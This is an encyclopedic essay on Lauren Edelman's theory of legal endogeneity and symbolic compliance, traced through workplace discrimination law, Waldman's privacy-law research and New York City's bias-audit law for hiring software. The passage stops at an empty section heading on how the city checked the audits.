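# Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity and symbolic compliance in AI ethics

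## Workplace discrimination law, where the theory was built

Legal endogeneity is the process by which the meaning of a law comes from the organizations it is meant to regulate. Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the theory over some 25 years of research on American employers and set it out in full in her 2016 book *Working Law*. A legislature passes a vague law, organizations respond with policies, offices and procedures that look like compliance, and judges eventually accept these as compliance, often without asking whether they work. Ari Waldman has since applied the theory to privacy law, and it now bears on disputes over artificial intelligence, such as those over software that employers use to screen job applicants. Most of the evidence for the theory still comes from employment discrimination.

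*Working Law* examines why employers' widespread, visible compliance with antidiscrimination law had brought so little equality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and large numbers of employers had adopted antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman accepted that workplaces had changed and that many more women and minorities held positions of responsibility. But as Carroll Seron (2018) points out in a review of the book, fifty years after the Act women and racial minorities had still not reached parity in earnings or mobility, and the gap had grown since 1980.

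Edelman had been working on a version of this question since *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), where she asked why more and more employers gave their nonunion workers due process protections, meaning formal rules for fair treatment on the job. No statute directly required these protections, and no union had bargained for them. She argued that law changes how employers govern their workers even where it doesn't directly require anything, because employers want to look legitimate in a society where people take law seriously.

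Edelman argued that the meaning of a vague law is partly endogenous, in that it develops within the field the law regulates. The usual view treats law as exogenous, a command from outside that firms obey or disobey but whose meaning they do not shape. In her account, employers and their advisers work out what a law-abiding company looks like, and the idea spreads until everyone, including judges, takes it for granted.

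Legal endogeneity differs from lobbying, which tries to shape the text of a law before it passes. Legal endogeneity can occur even if the text stays exactly as its sponsors wrote it. It also differs from regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, because it can occur without a friendly regulator or favors. A judge who sympathizes with employees can take part in it without noticing.

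### Six stages, from statute to courtroom

Consider a company's procedure for handling complaints of sexual harassment. Edelman's theory follows such a procedure through six stages.

The process begins with ambiguous law. Title VII does not define discrimination or specify what evidence proves it. It also does not mention harassment, so an employer reading the statute in 1980, for example, could not learn from it what to do about a supervisor who propositions his staff. Courts built two main theories of liability on the statute: disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others, and disparate treatment, where the employer treats someone worse because of race or sex and the employee must show intent. By Seron's account, Edelman traces a drift over the decades from disparate impact toward disparate treatment, which is much harder for an employee to prove.

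Human resources staff, employment lawyers, management consultants and insurers that cover employee lawsuits then frame the law for managers by explaining what it requires, and all of them can benefit if managers find it frightening. Edelman analyzed human resources journals and found that writers there described the law as hostile, volatile and uncertain. They told employers that harassment suits were a serious risk and that an internal complaint procedure would reduce it.

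So the company creates the procedure, along with a written policy and an officer to run it. These are symbolic structures, meaning that they signal attention to law whether or not they achieve the law's purpose. According to Seron's summary of the book, the federal government devised many of these structures first, then government contractors and universities copied them, and other private employers followed. They copied largely for legitimacy among their peers. Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger had already used grievance procedures as their test case in a 1999 article, whose subtitle calls the procedures a "rational myth".

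Once the procedure is running, the organization begins to recast its legal duties in terms of management aims such as efficiency and lower litigation risk, a process called managerialization. For example, when an employee reports that her supervisor harasses her, the human resources officer, whose job is to keep the department working and the company out of court, may treat the complaint as a personality conflict or a case of poor management. The officer then moves her to another team or sends the supervisor on a course, and nobody decides whether the supervisor broke the law. The same recasting turned civil rights programs into diversity programs, some of which came to include differences in dress style alongside differences in race.

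The fifth stage is mobilization, or whether employees use their rights. An employee who sees a policy and a complaint office may conclude that the company is fair and that her bad experience is not a legal matter. Or she may complain internally, get nowhere, and consult a lawyer, who warns her that a company with a good procedure is hard to beat in court. Experiments give some support to the first possibility. Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues found in 2013 that white and male participants judged a hypothetical company to be fairer to minorities and women when its description included diversity structures, even when they also read evidence that those groups had done badly there. These participants were onlookers, however, so the finding is weaker evidence of what a harassed employee would think.

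Finally, if she sues anyway, the case may end in what Edelman calls judicial deference, where a judge treats a structure as evidence of compliance without examining whether it works. The judge observes that the company had a complaint procedure and finds for the company. Lawyers and human resources writers report the decision, other companies conclude that a complaint procedure protects them, and the process starts again with that idea of compliance more firmly established.

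Symbolic compliance can occur in good faith. It means having compliance structures without the result that the law seeks, and a human resources director can sincerely believe in the procedures involved. Critics of corporate compliance often call it "compliance theater", which suggests a deliberate show. Some managers do use performance evaluations and progressive discipline to cover up discrimination, but Edelman's theory does not depend on such cases. A company therefore cannot rebut a charge of symbolic compliance by proving its good intentions, and a procedure's failure does not prove that anyone was cynical.

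### How complaint procedures acquired legal weight

The Supreme Court considered harassment procedures in three cases. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), it held that a hostile work environment can violate Title VII. The bank had argued that it could not be liable, because it had a policy against discrimination and a grievance procedure that the employee, Mechelle Vinson, never used. The Court rejected this argument, noting that the policy did not specifically address sexual harassment and that the procedure apparently required Vinson to complain first to her supervisor, the alleged harasser. It added that the argument would have been substantially stronger if the procedure had been better designed to encourage victims to come forward.

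Employers could read that as guidance on how to design their complaint procedures. Twelve years later, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (both 1998), the Court turned the hint into a formal defense. An employer is in principle liable for a supervisor's harassment. But if the harassment did not lead to a tangible job action such as dismissal or demotion, the employer can avoid liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. Having a complaint procedure helps the employer prove both points, and an employee's unreasonable failure to use it will normally be enough to prove the second.

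As written, the defense tests the quality of an employer's compliance efforts. The city lost in *Faragher* because it had never distributed its policy to the lifeguards it was supposed to protect. Applying the defense amounts to deference in Edelman's sense only when a judge doesn't ask whether the employer took reasonable care, or asks and ignores the answer.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) gives *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a 2000 decision by a federal district court in New York, as a stark example. The employee said that her supervisor had harassed her, and the employer pointed to its policy and complaint procedure. She replied that the policy told her to report to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise protection from retaliation. She testified that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to use it. The court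 acknowledged the defects but ruled for the employer, observing that "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do." The Supreme Court had singled out the same kind of reporting rule as a flaw in *Meritor* fourteen years earlier.

In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), by contrast, the court examined the employer's policy and how it had been used, rather than deferring to it. The company had refused a woman a promotion and defended itself with its antinepotism policy, since her husband also worked there. But promoting her would not have broken the policy, the company had not applied it to many male applicants whose wives were employees, and it had never mentioned the policy to her until she filed her complaint. The court ruled in her favor. Scrutiny can also favor the employer. In *Schartz v. Unified School District No. 512* (1997), the court examined how a school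 had applied its discipline policy to a teacher, found that it had followed the steps properly, and ruled for the school on his age discrimination claim. Krieger and colleagues do not count either ruling as deference.

### Measuring deference

Individual cases can illustrate deference but can't show how common it was, so Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They drew the sample from the legal database Westlaw by listing about 51,000 district and circuit court opinions in date order and taking every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how each opinion treated 45 types of structure, from grievance procedures and employee handbooks to layoff plans.

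The coding separated three levels. Reference means that the judge mentions a structure. Relevance means that the judge treats it as bearing on whether discrimination occurred. Deference means that the judge infers nondiscrimination from it without real scrutiny. The judge might never consider whether the structure was adequate, call it adequate while reciting facts that plainly showed otherwise, or admit that it was inadequate and rely on it anyway. The coders did not count a response as deference if the judge analyzed the structure's quality at all, even poorly, so the measure probably understates how easily judges are swayed by structures.

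Relevance and deference both rose over the period. District court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 percent of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35 percent by 1999. In the circuit courts, which hear appeals, the sample contains no deference before 1980, but the share rose to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. These figures are seven-year moving averages from the 2015 article. According to Seron, *Working Law* extends the case analysis to 2014 and describes the same movement from reference through relevance to deference.

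The circuit court trend fits the theory well. The district court trend is weaker support, since it starts high and rises modestly. Part of the rise may also have occurred because employers had more structures by 1999 than in 1970, which gave judges more of them to cite. The Supreme Court's 1998 decisions cannot explain much of the trend, which was under way long before them. Edelman and colleagues also found deference to be more likely in disparate treatment cases than in hostile environment cases, even though the Court had made complaint procedures relevant in the latter. They explain that judges have little direct evidence of whether a manager intended to discriminate, and a formal evaluation system looks like a sign of rational, fair management. Deference was most likely when the plaintiff lacked clout.

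### What deference costs an employee

Krieger and colleagues studied who won, which the 2011 article did not cover, using 989 opinions from the same sample. Employees won at least in part in 43 percent of the sample's opinions. The study used logistic regression to model how each factor changes the odds of such a victory, holding constant the plaintiff's race, sex and occupation, the type of court and motion, the legal theory, the year and several other things.

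The coefficient for each structure to which the judge deferred is -1.10. A logistic coefficient acts on the odds through the exponential function, and e to the power -1.10 is about 0.33, so each such structure cuts the employee's odds to a third. An employee with an even chance has odds of 1 to 1. After one act of deference they are 1 to 3, a 25 percent chance of winning anything. After two they are 1 to 9, or 10 percent. The same arithmetic for the other ways of treating a structure gives this:

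| What the judge does with one structure | Coefficient | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to it | -1.10 | about 25% |
| Examines it and finds it adequate | -1.19 | about 23% |
| Examines it and finds it inadequate | +4.23 | about 99% |

An unexamined policy is thus associated with almost as large a loss for the employee as a policy that judges examined and found adequate. Unexamined policies are also more common. On average, judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion without examining them and found 0.22 adequate after scrutiny.

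The causation could run backwards, with judges who have already decided for the employer citing its grievance procedure to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues concede that they cannot observe how judges reason, but they offer several checks. If conservative judges were using structures as a pretext, controlling for judicial ideology should shrink the coefficient, but it barely changes (-1.11). Comparing opinions by the same judge, which removes anything fixed about that judge's temperament or politics, gives a coefficient of -1.17.

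They also separately analyzed 450 opinions on employers' motions for summary judgment in disparate treatment cases. Summary judgment ends a case without a trial, and the judge must not draw inferences against the party resisting the motion, here the employee. Concluding that a company probably did not discriminate because it has a formal policy is such an inference. A judge who wanted to justify a ruling would be unlikely to choose reasoning that invites reversal on appeal, so if deference were mostly conscious strategy, it should disappear from these opinions or stop predicting who wins. It still predicts who wins, with a coefficient of -1.18. The researchers conclude that deference is mostly a mental shortcut that judges take without noticing they are making an inference.

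These checks make deliberate pretext look unlikely as the main explanation, but they do much less to rule out differences in the strength of the cases. None of the models includes a measure of how good the employee's evidence was. Comparing judges with themselves does not solve this problem, because the same judge may mention a grievance procedure only in passing when a claim is hopeless and examine it closely when the evidence of discrimination is strong. Judges are also less likely to examine a policy that the employee's lawyers never attacked. The very large coefficient for structures found inadequate raises a similar concern. In a case like *McDowell*, finding that the company misused its policy is nearly the same as finding that it discriminated, so the judge's treatment of the structure is hard to separate from the verdict.

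Krieger and colleagues reply that the direction of causation is not essential to their argument. Whatever moved the judge, the published opinion shows an employer winning with a policy the court did not examine, and other employers will learn that such a policy can succeed. That seems right about how courts influence companies, but it does not establish that employees lose cases they would have won with a more careful judge. It is fairly well established that deference became more common and that it is associated with defeat for employees, but how many verdicts it changed is unknown.

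Liberal judges in the study were more favorable to employees on average, but, surprisingly, their deference was associated with a larger drop in employees' odds of winning. By the published coefficients, one act of deference cuts those odds to about a fifth of what they would otherwise be before a fairly liberal judge, and to about half before a fairly conservative one. Krieger and colleagues suggest that outward signs of due process may impress liberals more. If so, the result illustrates how endogeneity differs from capture, since the judges most affected are those least inclined to favor employers. The result is fragile, however, and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in some of their alternative models.

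### Which structures work

Some compliance structures work, which complicates Edelman's argument. In a 2006 study, *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, on which Krieger and colleagues rely, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared corporate programs. Programs that held the company accountable for tangible goals, such as agreements with the federal contracting office that set targets and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, increased the number of both groups in management. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and minority networking programs did little, and may even have harmed some minority groups. All of these programs look like compliance from outside, so a judge who checks only that a program exists cannot tell an effective employer from an ineffective one.

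This leaves a gap in the theory, which contributors to a 2019 symposium on *Working Law* in *Law & Social Inquiry* addressed. In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, Albiston (2019) asked under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective, why some symbols of compliance catch on and others do not, and whether legal reform can limit endogeneity. In *Political Economy and Working Law*, Stryker (2019) argued that managerialization usually hurts equality at work, but not always. She attributed the harm to the setting, a market economy and a liberal legal order whose logics reinforce each other and block the reforms that would make judges look more closely.

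Advocates of what legal scholars call new governance, including Susan Sturm and Orly Lobel, want courts and agencies to encourage employers to design their own compliance systems, arguing that employers know their workplaces better than regulators do. This approach depends on someone being able to tell a working system from a cosmetic one. Krieger and colleagues doubt that courts can, since by 1999 judges were deferring to such systems in a third of opinions. They advise judges to let employees gather evidence of how a procedure has worked in practice, and employees' lawyers to seek that evidence. They advise agencies to recommend policies or offices to employers only alongside tangible measures of whether discrimination falls.

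## Privacy law and Waldman's use of the theory

Technology companies employ thousands of privacy officers, lawyers and engineers, and legislators keep adding rules for them to apply. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) asked why this did so little for the people whose data the companies collect. He argued that privacy law is going through the process Edelman found in employment law, with trainings, audits and paper trails replacing protection.

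From 2017 to 2019, Waldman attended conferences of privacy professionals and interviewed people he met there. He also interviewed staff at technology companies and at the firms that sell them compliance services, watched demonstrations of those firms' products, and drew on an earlier twenty-month series of interviews. Because interviewees may flatter themselves, he also studied webinars, blogs and trade journals in which professionals address one another. This is good evidence of how the industry talks about privacy law, but not of how common each attitude is, since people at conferences are not a representative sample.

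### Google and Facebook under FTC orders

One of the article's examples, the privacy assessments that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required of Google and Facebook, covers all six stages of Edelman's theory, though the evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

The FTC is the main federal privacy enforcer in the United States, but its authority comes largely from a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It usually ends a case with a consent decree, a settlement in which the company promises to change its conduct. Lawyers study these decrees to learn what the law requires, but their wording is often vague. For example, the FTC has repeatedly faulted companies for failing to inform consumers "adequately", without defining the term. In 2011 Google agreed to a decree that required a "comprehensive privacy program" and an assessment of it roughly every two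 years by a qualified, independent assessor. Facebook agreed to similar terms later that year. The decrees required assessments rather than audits. Auditors examine evidence and reach their own conclusions, whereas assessors can rely on management's assertions and measure the company against goals that management has set.

Privacy officers, lawyers and consultants then explain such duties to managers, often as risks to the company. Waldman documents this framing across the industry, though he has no record of how Google's lawyers framed the 2011 decree. A deputy general counsel told him that many privacy risk programs dealt mainly with risks to the organization, such as fines, lawsuits and testifying before Congress. Yet his interviewees recognized that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, addresses risks to individuals. Framing the law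 as a threat can still help users, because a possible fine of 4 percent of global revenue makes executives take privacy seriously.

Google's first assessment covered about six months, ending in April 2012. In wording that closely followed the decree, the assessor found that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers to questions as evidence. The assessor also concluded that Google's controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection, citing the company's description of its program. Waldman read a redacted copy, which may have left out other evidence, but the reasoning he could see is circular. According to Waldman's *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), Uber's assessors did much the same, relying on written policies and interviews with executives.

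Inside Google, privacy review became a routine step in product development. A former employee recalled a manager saying "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." Other companies buy much of this work from vendors, whose software fills in templates, keeps records and prepares clients for audits. The International Association of Privacy Professionals listed 51 such vendors in its 2017 directory and 192 a year later. Waldman found that vendors mostly promised to reduce the cost and effort of preparing for audits, and he objects that their products narrow privacy to whatever programmers can put into code. Small companies depend on vendors most because they can't afford large privacy departments.

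The next stage is mobilization, when users might assert their rights. Eleven of the thirteen compliance professionals Waldman asked agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." Waldman infers that such a log puts users and regulators on the defensive. He also cites a survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues in which more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share their information with anyone. These people may well see no reason to complain. But Waldman identifies nobody who dropped a claim because of a company's records, and courts already dismiss many privacy suits for lack of concrete harm.

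Finally, the regulator accepts the structure. When members of the public commented on the proposed Facebook decree, the FTC told many of them that stronger audits were unnecessary because the assessments would be an important means of monitoring the company. Waldman writes that Facebook was then able to lie routinely in its assessments, and that the FTC's 2019 settlement again let assessors rely on documents Facebook gave them. The FTC, however, announced that the 2019 terms required assessors to do their own fact-gathering and testing and barred them from relying primarily on management's assertions. Waldman's source for the lies is the government's own 2019 complaint against Facebook, so the assessments may have delayed action against the company but did not prevent it.

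### Deference without judges

Several of Waldman's other examples are not deference by the standard of Edelman's court study. In a complaint against the online retailer Toysmart, the FTC only mentioned that the company displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification firm. The FTC later sued TRUSTe for failing to recertify websites every year as promised. In another case, the FTC alleged that the advertising company ValueClick had not encrypted sensitive data to industry standards. Industry had set the standard, as the theory predicts, but the FTC used it against the company.

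A coded sample of court opinions like Edelman's would be almost impossible to assemble in privacy law. Waldman notes in his 2022 article that of the 271 privacy and security actions the FTC had reported since 1998, only three ended in a federal court opinion. The rest ended in consent orders or default judgments, so judges have had few chances to defer. Researchers could instead code the assessments, recording what evidence each assessor examined and what the FTC did next. Waldman discusses only a handful of them. His evidence that companies build paper structures is fairly strong, but his evidence that regulators defer to those structures consists of suggestive cases. He gives no rate or trend and doesn't compare results with and without deference.

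### Clear rules that require only paperwork

Waldman changes Edelman's account of what makes a law vulnerable to symbolic compliance. Edelman's theory begins with vague law, which is common in privacy. The GDPR, for instance, requires privacy "by design and by default", and an advisory group of European regulators added little beyond advice to put privacy at the forefront of product development. But companies also have clear duties that they can meet without collecting any less data. They must keep records of how they process data, and many must appoint a data protection officer or write an impact assessment before risky processing.

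Privacy law contains many clear rules that companies can obey without handling personal data more carefully. Waldman argues that these rules encourage symbolic compliance as much as vague ones do. They resemble a traffic rule that requires drivers to keep a log of their trips. Such a rule is as clear as a speed limit, but it doesn't control how people drive, so a reckless driver can obey it.

This refines Edelman's theory more than it corrects it. Waldman himself finds the idea in her discussion of the harassment cases, where the Supreme Court gave employers a defense that rests partly on having a procedure. *Let's Talk* (2019), an article on financial regulation, likewise lists a lack of clear outcome measures among the causes of symbolic compliance that Edelman identified. The refinement still matters in practice because more detailed rules, the usual remedy for vagueness, will not help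 if the details concern only paperwork.

Some scholars think privacy law is less vague than it looks. Margot Kaminski argues that the GDPR's terms become clear when read with regulators' guidance, and Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that lawyers can work out what "adequate" notice means from the FTC's decrees. Waldman replies that the FTC brings only about ten privacy cases a year, and that companies can entrench their own interpretations while they wait for official ones.

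Waldman also thought the process could still be stopped. When he wrote, the GDPR was less than two years old and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which lets people opt out of the sale of their data, was just taking effect. He conceded it was hard to assess legal endogeneity in such a new field. Edelman had been much less hopeful about reversing it in employment law.

### Reforms

Waldman would hold companies accountable for results. Courts could hold them liable for badly designed products, as they do with carmakers, or treat them as fiduciaries with duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality to users, like those doctors and lawyers owe the people they serve. Congress would make it easier for the FTC to write detailed rules and would let individuals sue. The FTC would require genuine audits modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires public companies to have independent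 audit committees and makes executives sign financial statements. Companies would judge managers by whether a new product collects as little data as possible, rather than by whether someone completed an impact assessment.

Some of these reforms could become symbolic too. An audit committee is itself a structure, and Waldman admits that audits leave much of the oversight in private hands. Private lawsuits would send disputes to the courts, where Edelman first found judges deferring to symbolic structures. The legal scholar Julie Cohen, whose work Waldman relies on heavily, doubts the fiduciary proposal. In the Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, she argues that duties based on relationships are too general for mass-market services. She trusts her desk chair not to collapse, for example, but if it did, manufacturing specifications and product safety law would be more useful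 than talk about her relationship with the manufacturer. Several privacy officers also wanted specific rules. One told Waldman that a clear requirement would let them say to executives, "look, we have to do this."

### From company routine to new statutes

In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman used nearly four years of fieldwork to explain why employees who sincerely care about privacy have so little effect on products. Managers move budgets away from privacy, isolate privacy staff from other departments and place them under executives with other priorities. They also favor a narrow idea of privacy as users' choice and consent. With repetition, employees come to believe that the resulting routine is what privacy law requires. The book gives a more detailed account of managerialization and, like Edelman's theory, does not depend on bad faith.

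In his 2022 article, Waldman finds these routines in proposed legislation. By his count, members of Congress had introduced eleven comprehensive privacy proposals in four years, and legislators in 28 states had introduced 39 bills. Most combined individual rights, such as the right to delete one's data, with internal compliance structures. Ten would have written into law some or all elements of the privacy programs that the FTC had required since Google's decree. The SAFE DATA Act, a bill in Congress, would have let companies comply by following rules written by an industry standards body. If Waldman is right, company practice can become law through legislatures, without any judge deferring to it.

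The bills' similarity has other possible explanations. Anu Bradford attributes the spread of European-style rules to the EU's market power, and Anupam Chander, Kaminski and William McGeveran credit privacy advocates in California. Waldman answers that many of the practices are older than both the GDPR and the CCPA. But some of those practices were responses to government. Companies wrote internal rules to follow a 1995 EU directive, the FTC imposed Google's program, and a federal report had recommended rights of access and deletion in 1973. Companies plainly influenced these laws but did not invent everything in them.

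By then Waldman had also become less confident in reforms to the existing system. In the 2022 article, he calls for stronger public institutions, unions for technology workers and a role for marginalized groups in regulation.

### Privacy officers and regulators who push back

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) takes a more favorable view of privacy officers. It draws on interviews with chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders. These officers treated legal rules as a minimum, and several Americans described themselves as stewards of customers' data. If the officers interviewed are typical, vague law can help users, because it gives a committed officer room to ask for more than the rules specify. Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the research to five countries, conducting what Mulligan called "scores of interviews"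 (IAPP, *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*).

But leaders in a profession are probably not typical of it, and officers with high standards may still have little influence on products. In earlier research, Waldman found that engineers often made privacy decisions ad hoc and put speed and efficiency first. A former chief privacy officer told him, "We really serve two masters: the regulators and our bosses." Both sides may be right about the people they interviewed. Neither set of interviews measures whether companies with strong privacy officers collect less data.

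Supporters of this kind of shared regulation argue that companies have expertise that governments lack and can adapt faster than formal rules. They accept that it works only if a strong regulator is ready to punish companies that abuse it. Waldman replies that the arrangement weakens the regulator, because Congress has less reason to pay for FTC auditors when companies hire their own.

In *Beyond Endogeneity*, Gilad (2014) argues that the general theory gives regulators too small a role. In Gilad's model, regulators and business professionals each try to frame what a rule is about, and its practical meaning develops through their agreements and disputes. Some of Waldman's material fits this model. The Texas attorney general's office interpreted general language in a federal children's privacy law as forbidding companies to collect location data from children under thirteen. California's attorney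 general turned a vague requirement for "conspicuous" privacy policies into specific recommendations on readability and design. Companies do not always decide what vague law means, and their influence probably depends on how actively regulators contest it.

### Whether the laws change what companies collect

Researchers can test privacy laws more directly by measuring what websites do with people's data, an outcome that interviews and compliance records don't measure. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), an international study of web tracking, leaves the effect of privacy laws an open question and notes that opt-out laws like California's allow tracking unless users act. *PrivAudit* (2026) notes that a website can pass on a user's opt-out signal correctly while data collection continues, a distinction that matters for symbolic compliance. It compares websites subject to the CCPA with websites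 that are not, under six privacy settings, to see whether collection changes. *RegTrack* (2026) varies the browser, the user's location, the country hosting the website and the user's consent choice, which helps to separate the effect of law from other influences.

Their results will need careful interpretation. *From Legal Text to Tech Specs* (2025) finds that even privacy provisions that seem clear and specific leave engineers with many questions about how to apply them, so a company may fail to protect users because the provisions are hard to apply. *SoK* (2023), a review by computer scientists and legal scholars, warns against generalizing from one law, period or culture to another. Continued tracking would also not be enough to confirm Waldman's theory, because weak enforcement or a law that permits tracking by default could cause it too.

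## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use software to screen job applicants must commission a bias audit and publish a summary of the results. The audit tests whether the software selects or scores demographic groups at different rates. Companies can satisfy many privacy rules, by contrast, without anyone measuring what happens to users' data. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, becoming the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial software. An audit is a harder test for Edelman's theory than a grievance procedure because it can show that the employer's own tool puts women or minorities at a disadvantage.

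### Who decides whether a tool needs an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and notify applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for a human review, but the employer need not provide one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must at least test for disparate impact by race, ethnicity and sex. It sets no limit on how large a disparity may be, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

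The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defined this narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose two companies buy the same résumé-scoring software. One ranks applicants mainly by their scores, while the other gives the score the same weight as an interview and a writing test. The law requires only the first company to have an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgment.

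This fits Edelman's prediction that regulated organizations determine what a law means in practice, but vague wording is only part of the reason. The DCWP's three criteria are fairly specific, but employers still have a lot of control because only they know how they weigh a score. Companies also influenced the wording itself. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. This was ordinary lobbying, which Edelman's theory does not require.

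### The impact ratio and missing applicants

The main measure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

Employers usually judge the result by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal employment regulation. A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible disparate impact and warrants further investigation, but the ratio alone does not prove or rule out discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the ratio but does not adopt the 0.8 threshold.

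Imagine a tool that selects 200 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women. The rates are 20 and 17 percent, so the ratio is 0.85 and the tool passes. But another 400 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected only 20 of them. The city's rules leave such applicants out of the ratio, although the published summary must give their number. The true result depends on who they were:

| The 400 applicants of unrecorded sex | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
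|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 20% | 17% | 0.85 |
| Half men and half women, selected equally often | 17.5% | 15% | 0.86 |
| All women | 20% | 13.6% | 0.68 |
| All men | 15.7% | 17% | 1.08 |
| The 20 selected were men, the 380 rejected were women | 21.6% | 12.3% | 0.57 |

The extreme cases are unlikely, but the published ratio does not rule them out. Researchers analyzed 44 published audits and found that most reported results that would not suggest a violation of the four-fifths rule, but the tools could often be in violation once the researchers allowed for missing demographic data. Some audits also combined data in ways outsiders could not follow, used test data instead of records from real hiring, or relied on measures that did not match how employers used the tools.

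Even a perfect impact ratio does not show that a tool picks suitable workers, because software that chose applicants at random would also have ratios close to 1. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the Civil Rights Act, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question to ask of any screening device under the Act is whether it measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to check this.

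### Why so few employers published audits

Edelman found that employers copied one another's compliance structures, largely to look legitimate. In New York, most employers seem not to have adopted the new structure of audits and notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for both on employers' websites, as job seekers might, about five months after enforcement began. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports (about 5 percent) and 13 notices (about 3 percent).

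These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. It may also have commissioned an audit and withheld the results to reduce its legal risk. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders see no evidence of compliance but cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law.

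The published audits probably do not represent all the tools in use. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this. An employer that expects a poor result could give the score less weight, conclude that the law no longer covers the tool, and publish nothing.

Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for the low numbers. A harassment complaint procedure helps an employer defend itself, whereas a published audit may give a rejected applicant statistics to use against the employer. When Wright and colleagues wrote, no federal body had offered a safe harbor to protect employers who published audits. The penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit can cost far more. But a count of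 websites can't show how many employers reasoned this way.

If this explanation is right, symbolic structures spread much more slowly when they expose employers to legal risk, even if they might make employers look responsible. But five months is a short time, and grievance procedures took decades to spread. Changes in federal policy could provide another test. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking disparate impact law, which should reduce the risk a poor ratio poses in federal enforcement. New York employers still face risks under state law, because legislators have written disparate impact into the statute. The law firm Schwartz and Perry says that change gives workers screened by algorithms a new basis for legal claims. Repeating the 2024 count could show whether publication has risen as the federal threat has receded.

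Lawyers' advice resembles the framing of legal risk that Edelman found in human resources journals. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that companies ask outside lawyers to review their existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings from opponents in court. It also urges them to keep organized records of their compliance efforts. But Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, go beyond paperwork by telling employers to test their tools for discriminatory effects even where no law requires an audit, and to record what they do about any they find.

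### The auditors' independence

The law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the audit's outcome. Yet the employer hires the auditor, and an auditor with a reputation for harsh findings may struggle to find clients. Auditors also depend on companies for data. Most employers lease their software from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data or the system's inner workings. The law places duties on employers but not on vendors.

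Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the New York audits. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Because the law left important terms unclear, auditors, vendors and employers worked out much of its practical meaning themselves. This is good evidence for an early stage of legal endogeneity, although 16 interviews cannot establish how common each practice is.

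In one vendor's audit, the auditor had to check whether the vendor's own bias tests met the audit criteria and whether the vendor's statements about the results were free from material misstatement. Like Google's privacy assessment, the audit started from the company's own work. A bias audit can still be more informative than that assessment because it reports selection rates that others can question.

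### How the city checked the audits

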